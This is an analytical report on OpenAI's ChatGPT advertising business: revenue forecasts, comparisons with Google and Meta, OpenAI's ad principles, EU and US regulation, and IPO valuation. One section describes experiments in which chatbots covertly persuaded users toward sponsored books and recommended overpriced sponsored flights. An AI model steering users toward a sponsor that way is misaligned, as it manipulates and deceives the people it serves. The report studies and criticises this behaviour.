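Going from $2.5 billion to $100 billion in four years means multiplying revenue by 2.5 every year. But OpenAI will probably earn only about $0.8 billion from ads in 2026, which raises the multiple:

(100 ÷ 0.8)^(1/4) = 3.3

The forecast requires the fastest growth in 2027, when revenue of $11 billion would be about 14 times the likely 2026 result. To reach that total from a run rate of $2 billion at the start of the year, OpenAI would have to end the year at about $20 billion if the rate rises in a straight line, or $33 billion if it rises by a constant percentage.

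Whether the forecast looks possible depends on how one extrapolates the autumn's growth. The run rate doubled in the 86 days to 25 November. If it kept doubling at that pace, OpenAI would earn about $12 billion from advertising in 2027 and beat its forecast. If it kept adding $1 billion every 86 days, OpenAI would earn about $4 billion. Percentage growth had already slowed since the summer, even with help from new countries and holiday shopping, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

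### What each user would have to be worth

Dividing $100 billion by 2.75 billion users gives about $36 per user per year. Large advertising companies already earn more than that:

| Service | Annual revenue | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads, November 2026 | $2 billion | 1.2 billion weekly | $1.70 |
| ChatGPT ads, 2030 forecast | $100 billion | 2.75 billion weekly | $36 |
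| Meta, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $258 billion | 3.64 billion daily | $71 |
| Google Search, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $253 billion | 4 to 5 billion (a guess) | $51 to $63 |

The Meta figures come from *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) and cover all its revenue, nearly all of which is advertising. Meta counts daily users of its apps. A weekly count would be larger, which would bring Meta's revenue per user closer to OpenAI's target. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) is the source for Google's revenue.

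The user forecast looks reasonable. ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in the year to September 2026, and needs to grow only about 22% a year to reach 2.75 billion by the end of 2030. User growth alone would multiply ad revenue by 2.3, so revenue per user would also have to rise about 22-fold to meet the ad revenue forecast.

Some reports give a much higher target of nearly $60 per user in 2030, up from $3.50 in 2026 and $12 in 2027. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026) notes that this would match Meta's figure. But $60 from each of 2.75 billion people would be $165 billion, well above the $102 billion forecast, so OpenAI must have based the target on a smaller group. Dividing its revenue forecasts by the per-user targets gives about 690 million people in 2026 and 1.7 billion in 2030, perhaps only those who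 can see ads.

An average also hides large differences between countries. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* assumes that only 10% of ChatGPT's users will be in the US and Canada by 2030. EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott believes OpenAI expects about half of its ad revenue to come from the US. Together, these figures imply annual ad revenue of about $180 per user in North America, the price of nine months of ChatGPT Plus, and $20 per user elsewhere.

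### Enough ads, at a high enough price

Digiday also reports revenue per query, or user request, of 0.2 cents in 2026 and 4.1 cents in 2030. It attributes these figures to EMARKETER, but they are probably OpenAI's. Digiday also credits EMARKETER with the figures of $3.50 and $60 per user, which are OpenAI's, and dividing these by the revenue per query gives a consistent four to five requests per user a day in both years.

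At 4.1 cents each, a thousand requests have to earn $41. The number of ads this takes depends on the price:

| Price per thousand showings | Ads needed per request |
|---|---|
| $15 | 2.7 |
| $25 | 1.6 |
| $60 | 0.7 |

ChatGPT shows one ad unit at a time. Even if an ad followed every answer, OpenAI would need to earn $41 per thousand showings (CPM) to meet the forecast. But many requests, such as those about homework or broken code, have nothing to do with buying. If one in five requests is related to buying, the ads on those requests would have to earn $205 per thousand showings. At $5 per click, users would have to click on about 4% of the ads shown, roughly four times the rate ChatGPT ads have been getting. Google's search ads can exceed 4%, so this is possible, but ChatGPT's ads would have to become nearly as good as Google's at getting clicks.

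People would also have to keep using ChatGPT as much as they do now. Daily time per active user fell from 25.2 minutes to 20.6 between 2 March and 11 May, according to Apptopia data cited by Digiday. The data don't link the decline to ads, but less time in ChatGPT leaves fewer opportunities to show them.

### EMARKETER's forecast

The best-known challenge to OpenAI's figures is a forecast EMARKETER made in May. Elliott published the full version in June, and in July EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target* compared the forecast with OpenAI's target.

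EMARKETER builds its estimates from economic conditions, past trends in ad spending, companies' reported revenue, other firms' forecasts, data on how people spend their time, and interviews with executives at agencies, brands and publishers. This is closer to informed judgment than to a formula that an outsider could rerun. Elliott (2026), in *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, expects US spending on ads in and around AI to rise from $32 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030. Most of it goes to Google. The table below converts the shares in EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* into dollars:

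| Where the ad appears (US only) | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results, beside an AI answer | $26.4 billion | $39.6 billion |
| AI search conversations, such as Google's AI Mode | About $5 billion | About $23 billion |
| Chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot | Under $1 billion | $5.4 billion |

Elliott gives three reasons for the low figure in the last row. Chatbots have room for fewer ads than a page of search results, and he thinks they would need an ad in almost every commercial answer to reach even $5.4 billion. He expects ChatGPT's price for showing an ad a thousand times to fall from $60 at launch to about $15 by 2030. He also thinks most people will do most of their AI searching on Google.

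EMARKETER's July article compares its US forecast of $5.4 billion with OpenAI's worldwide target of $100 billion, a gap of about 95%. The 90% shortfall is correct only against the roughly $50 billion that Elliott thinks OpenAI expects from the US. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* points out that EMARKETER did not forecast OpenAI's global revenue. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin*, mistakenly called $5.4 billion the entire market for chatbot ads. If the US supplies half of the revenue, EMARKETER's forecast implies at most about $11 billion worldwide in 2030, the amount OpenAI expected to earn in 2027.

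After the August announcement, EMARKETER repeated the $5.4 billion figure. Elliott praised the "amazing speed" of OpenAI's start but still expected the company to miss its goals "by a country mile".

EMARKETER's forecaster was right about 2026, but his 2030 figure now looks low. When EMARKETER made the forecast in May, ChatGPT's ad run rate was probably around $200 million. By late November it was $2 billion. If half of that came from the US, ChatGPT's US ad revenue would need to grow only about 60% a year to reach the forecast $5.4 billion in 2030, even without any revenue from other chatbots. A young business's growth can slow that much, but it would be a sharp change from doubling in three months.

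EMARKETER (2026) also describes a less pessimistic scenario for chatbots, in which their ads, including those in Google's Gemini, take a large part of the money now going to the other two categories. Elliott himself doubts this, saying the most optimistic industry forecasts would need AI to replace search entirely and AI ads to be the most effective form of advertising ever. OpenAI's $100 billion target doesn't require that much, since it is about 40% of what Google Search earns now.

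### The comparison with Google and Facebook

Battelle is more impressed by OpenAI's start. In September he estimated that ChatGPT ads would bring in $500 million in their first full year. Adjusted for inflation, Google made $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, and Facebook made $80 million after it launched ads in its News Feed.

He then applied those companies' five-year growth to OpenAI's first-year figure. Even at Google's pace, OpenAI would reach only $33 billion in year five, far short of $100 billion.

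That result depends heavily on the first year. Growing from $0.5 billion to $33 billion, as Google's growth rate implies, is a 66-fold increase. OpenAI forecast only a 40-fold increase, but from a first-year figure that it has failed to reach. If OpenAI earned $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion in 2026 and then grew as Google did, it would reach $46 billion to $59 billion. The shortfall is smaller than Battelle calculated, but OpenAI would still have to grow about twice as much as Google did over the same number of years.

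Netflix is a less favorable precedent. It introduced ads in late 2022, and EMARKETER put its 2026 US ad revenue at only $3.26 billion, according to The Information. Its ad business took years to build even though it had a huge audience and well-known advertisers.

### Does OpenAI have to take money from Google and Meta?

Battelle's main argument is that OpenAI would have to take significant advertising share from companies that will fight to keep it. In 2001 less than 5% of marketing budgets went to digital advertising, so Google and Facebook grew as spending moved online. Digital now takes more than 70%, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple hold 63% of that.

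EMARKETER expects Meta to earn $243.46 billion from ads in 2026, or 26.8% of the world's digital ad revenue, according to The Keyword. That puts the worldwide digital ad market at about $908 billion. The 2030 forecast of $100 billion would be 11% of that 2026 market.

If the market grows 10% a year, it will add about $420 billion by 2030, and OpenAI could reach its target by capturing a quarter of that increase. At 5% a year, OpenAI would need half of the increase. Neither case requires anyone else's revenue to shrink, so Battelle overstates the point a little. By his figures, up to about $390 billion of offline spending could also still move online.

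But Meta and Google are leaving little advertising growth for others. EMARKETER expects Meta to add $47 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and Google to add $25 billion. Meta's expected increase alone is more than 50 times what ChatGPT ads will earn this year.

Google Search shows little sign of damage so far. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Search revenue growth did slow from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, a difference of about $4 billion a quarter, but ChatGPT ads earned perhaps $0.2 billion in the third quarter, which is too little to account for the slowdown.

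### Ads in rival assistants

Google is also the strongest competitor for advertising in AI products. It has run ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, since October 2024. It announced shopping ads for AI Mode in February 2026, when that product had more than 75 million daily users, and was testing two more formats there by May. Advertisers can reach all of these placements from their existing Google accounts.

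Gemini, Google's chatbot, has a billion users and could change the market more. In January Google had no immediate plans for ads in the app, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*, but EMARKETER expects them in 2027. While Gemini has no ads, ChatGPT users annoyed by ads can switch to it. Once Gemini has ads, those users would have less reason to switch, but OpenAI would face a second large seller of the same kind of ad, which would probably lower ad prices.

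Meta can profit from chatbot conversations without putting ads in them. Since December 2025, it has used what people tell its AI assistant to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Muse, the personal AI agent it launched in August, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by October.

Microsoft was selling ads in its chatbot years before OpenAI, and Amazon has them in its shopping assistant. Neither seems to have built a large business from them, since EMARKETER's 2026 total for ads in all US chatbots is under $1 billion. Elon Musk said in 2025 that xAI would let advertisers pay to appear in answers from its chatbot, Grok. Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024 but has since moved away from them, and Anthropic has chosen to keep Claude free of ads.

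Few rivals sell ads inside a general chatbot at a significant scale, so OpenAI leads that market by a wide margin. But the market is small, and the companies with the most advertisers are adding AI to products that already make money.

### The case for faster growth

The best argument for OpenAI's forecast is that users tell ChatGPT what they want. Google and Meta rely partly on inferring people's interests, whereas someone planning a first trail marathon may tell ChatGPT her budget, shoe size and race date. An ad that uses these details could be worth much more than one matched to the words "running shoes".

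Elliott responds that search ads worked because people using a search engine were often already looking for something to buy, while much of what people do with ChatGPT is writing, coding or research. The purchase data so far supports him. In Kaiser and Schulze's study, visitors from ChatGPT ads bought about a third as often as visitors from Google search ads. If stated wishes were already making ChatGPT's ads better, its visitors should have bought more often. But most of the study's data predates OpenAI's conversion campaigns.

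In April, Mobile Dev Memo, a site about mobile advertising, gave OpenAI "the benefit of the doubt" while it built conversion campaigns, which aim ads at the people most likely to buy. The site argued that selling ad impressions gets an ad business started, but that predicting who will buy raises revenue per user, as it did at Meta. It said it would become skeptical if OpenAI had not added conversion-optimized targeting and much better measurement within six to twelve months. OpenAI launched conversion campaigns after about three months, and it has many former Meta employees.

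The site had also roughly estimated that ads would earn just over $1 billion a year if OpenAI showed them to every free user worldwide. OpenAI reached that rate with nine established markets and doubled it by late November, so at least one outside estimate was too low.

A few analysts are as optimistic as OpenAI. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reports that New Street Research, a firm that advises investors, projected more than $100 billion in ad revenue within four years, a forecast MediaPost called "remarkably bullish".

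### A more likely range for 2030

| Basis for the 2030 figure | Worldwide ad revenue |
|---|---|
| EMARKETER's US forecast, doubled | About $11 billion |
| Estimate reported by Windows Central in January | $25 billion |
| Google's early growth from Battelle's first-year figure | $33 billion |
| Google's early growth from a likelier first-year figure | $46 billion to $59 billion |
| OpenAI's forecast | $100 billion |

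The first figure is probably too low, given how much the business has grown since May. Matching Google's early growth would be very hard in a market with such strong incumbents, so $50 billion or so is better treated as a ceiling than as a central estimate. About $25 billion seems more realistic. With 2.75 billion users, that would be about $9 per user, still five times the current figure. It would make OpenAI a major seller of advertising, but with a quarter of the revenue it told investors to expect.

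The $100 billion forecast is not impossible, but to meet it OpenAI would need to make its ads nearly as effective as Google's, show them after far more answers than it does now, and keep prices from falling as supply grows. Martin Peers of The Information has suggested that the company stop giving investors such distant forecasts because nobody can take them seriously.

The 2027 forecast is easier to check. To be on course for $11 billion that year, OpenAI needs an ad run rate of $8 billion to $11 billion by the end of June, at least four times the level before the holidays. If the run rate is still $4 billion at that point, the company will almost certainly miss its second yearly target too, and the later targets will be even harder to meet.

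## Limits set by users' trust and by law

OpenAI could earn more from each conversation by showing more ads, by using more of what people have told ChatGPT, or by letting advertisers influence the answers. It has promised never to do the last of these, and European law restricts the second. Users who dislike the ads can also leave for a chatbot without them, although Google is hiring someone to bring ads to Gemini, according to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*

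### OpenAI's promises, and how to check them

OpenAI published five advertising principles in January 2026. In one of them, "mission alignment", the company says that advertising always supports its mission and wider access to AI. This principle is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, but the other four are more specific.

"Answer independence" means that ads do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Recommending a shoe because its maker buys ads would break this promise, and so would training the model to give answers that lead to more ad clicks, even if no advertiser asked for it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that users cannot check whether the promise is kept without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

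An outsider cannot tell from a single ChatGPT answer whether advertising influenced it, but could test for influence by comparing thousands of answers to the same shopping questions from before and after a brand starts to advertise. If ChatGPT normally recommends the brand in 20% of its answers, about 1,100 answers from each period would usually be enough to detect a rise to 25%. Detecting a rise to 21% would take about 26,000 from each period, a total of roughly as many prompts as SE Ranking ran for its August study. The researcher would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new model or a better product. The test also would not detect a general tilt toward buying things that favored no particular brand.

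Labels are easier to check, since anyone with a free account can see whether an ad has one. An unlabeled paid recommendation inside an answer would be harder to detect, because it would look like any other recommendation.

OpenAI also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them user data. Outsiders can detect leaks that pass through a user's browser by recording what the browser sends. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of nine chatbots by IMDEA, a Spanish research organization. Six passed chat titles or links to trackers, and rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. These findings are not evidence that OpenAI gives chats to advertisers, and recording browser traffic would miss any data sent directly from OpenAI's servers to another company's.

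Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, a click can reveal something about a conversation to the advertiser. Suppose the shoe shop aims one ad at people with wide feet and gives it a separate landing page. Most people who arrive there have probably been discussing wide feet. That is harmless, but an advertiser could use the same method to infer that someone has been discussing debt or divorce.

"Choice and control" covers the settings for turning off personalization, clearing ad data and avoiding ads altogether. OpenAI would break this promise if it kept using old chats to choose ads after a user had turned personalization off. A researcher could test this by mentioning an unusual hobby in chats on a set of test accounts, turning personalization off in half of them and comparing the ads in later, unrelated chats. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether OpenAI deletes cleared data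 from its servers within 30 days, as its help page says.

Despite OpenAI's exclusions, ads will probably reach minors or appear in conversations on sensitive subjects more often by accident than on purpose. At $25 per thousand showings, an annual run rate of $2 billion requires about 219 million showings a day. If one in a thousand were misplaced, that would be about 219,000 ads daily. Testers could use scripted conversations to measure the errors on sensitive subjects. Errors about age are harder to test because OpenAI estimates it from signals such as how long an account has existed and how its usage changes over time.

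Under the last principle, "long-term value", OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It would break that promise if it chose one version of the product over another because people stayed longer, but only internal documents would show that it had done so.

### Why ads might change ChatGPT

The promise about time spent responds to a familiar argument against advertising:

1. An ad-funded service earns more when people use it more, because each extra request is another chance to show an ad.
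2. It also earns more when conversations lead to purchases, because advertisers will bid more.
3. The most helpful answer may do neither. It may be short, or it may tell the user to buy nothing.
4. As ad revenue grows, the company builds its budgets and forecasts on it, and rules that hold revenue back become more expensive to keep.
5. The company therefore has a growing reason to loosen its rules, even if it was sincere when it wrote them.

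OpenAI earns nothing extra when a Plus subscriber sends one more message, but it still pays for the answer. If a free user sends one more message and sees an ad, the ad can earn OpenAI many times what a short answer from a small model costs. Subscriptions still give OpenAI some reason to increase engagement, since people cancel services they rarely use.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to hold people's attention. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

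The company published the post on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, along with a Super Bowl campaign. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, the commercials were called "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation" and had the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up relatively little by refusing ads, and the campaign was an attempt to win customers from a rival. It also has not ruled out ads permanently, promising only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

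Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on 9 February, the day the ad test began. She had spent two years there as a researcher, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she explained her decision in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Hitzig does not object to ads in principle, since models are expensive to run. But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called "an archive of human candor". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she sees a serious risk of manipulation in using that archive for advertising and does not trust OpenAI to keep its promises.

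Sam Altman found Anthropic's commercials funny but said that OpenAI would never run ads like those they depicted. "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that," he said, as quoted in Communicate Online's *Anthropic Rejects Ads in Claude, Takes Aim at ChatGPT*. He added that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the whole US use Claude, which gives OpenAI a "differently shaped problem". His point about access is fair, but his claim that users would reject bad ads is weaker, because users would have to notice them first.

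### What OpenAI has changed since launch

| Subject | January or February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Also during image generation |
| Who can see them | Logged-in adults | Also logged-out users |
| Excluded subjects | "Sensitive or regulated topics like health" | "Sensitive topics, including personal health" |
| Targeting | A promise of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" | Custom audiences available |
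| Ways to avoid ads | A paid tier, then also a free option with lower limits | Several paid tiers and the free option |

Most of these changes make room for more ads or more precise ones, as the critics predicted. In the rule on excluded subjects, the word "regulated" has gone and "health" has become "personal health", so a general question about vitamins may now be eligible for ads. The new wording is a narrower promise, though it may only clarify how the rule always worked.

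OpenAI has a reasonable defense because it described many of the original limits as terms of a test. It told users in January that they would soon be able to ask questions about an ad, so Sponsored Agents were no surprise. Users can still avoid ads in the ways they could before, and there is no public evidence that advertisers influence answers.

OpenAI began using more personal information for ads earlier than the criticism suggests. In January it planned to choose ads "based on your current conversation", but when the test began 24 days later, it was also using past chats and past interactions with ads. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), the privacy policy for Europe now also mentions information from advertisers and data partners, including people's purchases. Like custom audiences, the use of this outside information is hard to reconcile with the help page's statement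 that ad information stays within ChatGPT, unless OpenAI means only that the information doesn't leave ChatGPT.

In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. A "native" ad takes the form of the material around it, which in a chatbot is conversation. OpenAI may have meant only Sponsored Agents, which it introduced 16 days later and which users reach by clicking an ad. A paid suggestion inside ChatGPT's own answer would be much more serious because it would break the promise of answer independence.

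### Experiments with ads in answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot is selling to them. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real Kindle catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

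| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

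The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. It counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Listing sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion had a very large one. The warning and labels did not reduce the effect of persuasion by a statistically significant amount. When the chatbot hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but fewer people noticed the bias.

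OpenAI sells placement, so the 26.8% rate for placement is the closest figure for its current ads. The match is loose because the sponsored books behind that figure had no labels and appeared among the chatbot's own suggestions, whereas ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear below the answer. The 61.2% rate for persuasion is a rough guide to what OpenAI gives up by keeping ads out of answers. Persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books 41 percentage points above chance, about six times the 7-point increase from placement, and advertisers would pay a lot for that larger effect.

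Participants could keep their book or take $1, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. People minded being steered, but most who had kept their book still wanted it. The stakes were small, and someone choosing a mortgage might be more careful, or angrier to learn of the sponsorship.

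Models seem to favor a sponsor readily when told to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in situations where a company's interests conflicted with the user's. Even when their instructions encouraged it only gently, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive sponsored option 83% of the time. In a related test, GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options 94% of the time.

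*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study on twelve models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The best defense was simply to ask for a table, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. This probably works because a table puts the prices side by side, but users who don't suspect anything have no reason to ask for one.

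Users would not detect the ads through a decline in general quality either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in answers lowered the models' scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

None of these experiments tested the format OpenAI sells, a labeled ad below an answer that the ad does not influence. They also used models that are now several releases old. They are better evidence about OpenAI's temptation to let ads influence answers, and about how few people would notice if it did, than about the ads people see today.

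### Have ads changed how people use ChatGPT?

OpenAI has become less specific about how ads affect users' trust. In March it said, without giving numbers, that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. In August, again without numbers, it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", which could be true even if they had fallen.

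ChatGPT's weekly users rose by half in the year to September, but daily time per active user fell by almost a fifth between early March and mid-May, according to Apptopia. Neither figure isolates the effect of ads, because new models, rival products and the school calendar also affect usage.

Comparing the US with Germany would be more informative, because Americans could see ads from February and Germans only from late August. If time per user fell more in the US than in Germany after February, ads would be a plausible cause. App-tracking firms such as Apptopia may already have the data.

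### European rules on personalized ads

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. They generally need explicit consent for personalized ads unless they can show a "legitimate interest", according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. A company cannot rely on that exception if users' rights outweigh its interest.

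Cornelißen explains that OpenAI's European policy relies on consent for personalized ads, which can draw on past chats, and on legitimate interest for generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalized ads begin, and those who agree can later withdraw their consent.

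The generic ads may be the bigger legal risk, because they are the only ads OpenAI launched with in Europe. A single chat can include someone's budget, debts and family problems, so an ad matched to it can be more personal than one based on years of web browsing. A regulator might decide that matching ads to chats needs consent too. Cornelißen points out that the policy gives only OpenAI's own view of the law, which no court or authority has endorsed. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest to measure how well ads work, so losing that argument could weaken its conversion campaigns.

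Rijo reports that Spain's data protection agency has asked for an EU-level review after the IMDEA study. The review would cover chatbots' trackers more broadly, but it could affect the tools that link ads to sales.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August, the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which makes it subject to the law's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

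OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its advertising system, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a searchable archive of its ads, which the DSA requires to show who paid for each ad, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria used to target particular groups. Outsiders could use the archive to check for narrow targeting and for ads that break OpenAI's policies. It wouldn't show whether an ad had influenced an answer, but it would give researchers the dates they need for a before-and-after test.

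The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which many conversations don't involve. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function as a related system, but the question is open. OpenAI could conceivably argue that the rules don't cover an ad beside a chat that involves no web search.

The DSA bans ads based on profiling when a service is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. But the ban covers "online platforms", a different legal category from search engines, so it may not apply to ChatGPT directly. This has little effect on revenue while OpenAI shows no ads to users it identifies as under 18. OpenAI's assessment of risks to minors will still have to address the teenagers its age prediction misses.

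Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). On revenue of $35 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, more than twice what ChatGPT ads will probably earn in 2026. The largest fine so far is €550 million, for the shopping site AliExpress.

### US law and open investigations

The US has no general federal rule requiring consent for personalized ads. The main national limit is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Disguising an ad as neutral advice or breaking a promise about privacy can be deceptive.

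OpenAI's principles can therefore have legal consequences. If the company let advertisers influence answers while telling users that it didn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. The obvious precedent is Facebook, which settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. This kind of enforcement is a slow check on an advertising business, since seven years passed between the two settlements.

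States have similar consumer protection laws, and a coalition of 42 state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). On 12 June New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on the coalition's behalf. It covered documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, and minors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI said that it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively", according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

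The investigation is not an accusation, and advertising is only one of its subjects. But the engagement records the states requested are important because they could show what no outside experiment would reveal, including whether OpenAI really avoids optimizing for time spent.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and sought damages and restrictions on the chatbot, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). The suit concerns safety claims rather than ads, but if it succeeds, it could encourage states to test OpenAI's claims about advertising in court too.

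### What a ban on personalization would cost

OpenAI has not published prices for ads with and without personalization, but the way advertisers bid shows why a ban would probably lower them. The most an advertiser can afford to pay for a thousand showings is:

1,000 × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a sale × value of a sale

Suppose a sale is worth $40 to the shoe shop. With personalization, 1% of people click and 5% of those buy, so showing the ad a thousand times is worth $20. Without personalization, ChatGPT no longer remembers that the runner has wide feet and shows her some shoes that won't fit. If the click rate falls to 0.8% and the purchase rate to 4%, a thousand showings are worth $12.80. Because both rates fall by a fifth, the value falls by 36%, and OpenAI would have to show 56% more ads to earn the same amount.

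The actual price could fall by less if it depends on the second-highest bid, as in a second-price auction. When only one shop wants to reach runners with wide feet, precise targeting means it faces little competition and pays a low price. Less precise targeting would put more shops in the same auction. This could matter quite a lot while many ChatGPT conversations attract few bidders.

Users often say what they want in the current chat, so a ban that still allowed ads based on that chat would leave OpenAI with its most useful information. A rule that also required consent to use the current chat for ads would hurt OpenAI much more.

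Under the consent rule, the average price depends on how many people opt in. With the same invented figures, showing an ad a thousand times would bring in an average of $14.60 if a quarter of users opted in and $16.40 if half did. OpenAI had no personalized ads in Europe to lose, so Europe's rules are holding back its future growth more than cutting its current revenue.

If half of the $2 billion advertising run rate came from personalized ads, a worldwide ban that lowered their price by 36% would cost OpenAI about $360 million a year, less than 1% of the company's total run rate. If ads brought in $25 billion in 2030 and half still came from personalized ads, the same ban would cost $4.5 billion, and OpenAI would have a much stronger reason to fight it.

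## What advertising adds to the IPO and the valuation

Investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly revenue because they are paying for many years of sales at once. If they pay $10 for each dollar of OpenAI's ad revenue, a ban on personalized ads that reduced revenue by $360 million a year would take $3.6 billion off the company's value. At the same multiple, ads that earn $2 billion a year would add $20 billion, which is 1.6% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI is trying to raise funds.

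### When OpenAI plans to list

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its IPO paperwork on 8 June 2026. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, the company had not chosen a listing date and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Submitting the draft early gave it the option of listing sooner.

In August OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise", as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. CNBC published her remarks on 19 August, twelve days before the ads announcement. On 12 September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

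Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 4 November that the company would be ready in 2027 and, when asked, that it could list that year, according to Kitson. By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Friar and Altman had already pointed to 2027, so the news was mainly the narrower window, although the headline calls it a delay. Three days later, Forlini gave the date only as "sometime in 2027".

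### From $852 billion to $1.25 trillion

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Completed round of $122 billion |
| July | $908 billion | Trades in existing shares |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' proposal |
| Mid-September | $1.5 trillion | What OpenAI thought it was worth |
| Later in September | At least $1.4 trillion | Target for a $30 billion round |
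| Since late October | $1.25 trillion | Target for a $20 billion round |

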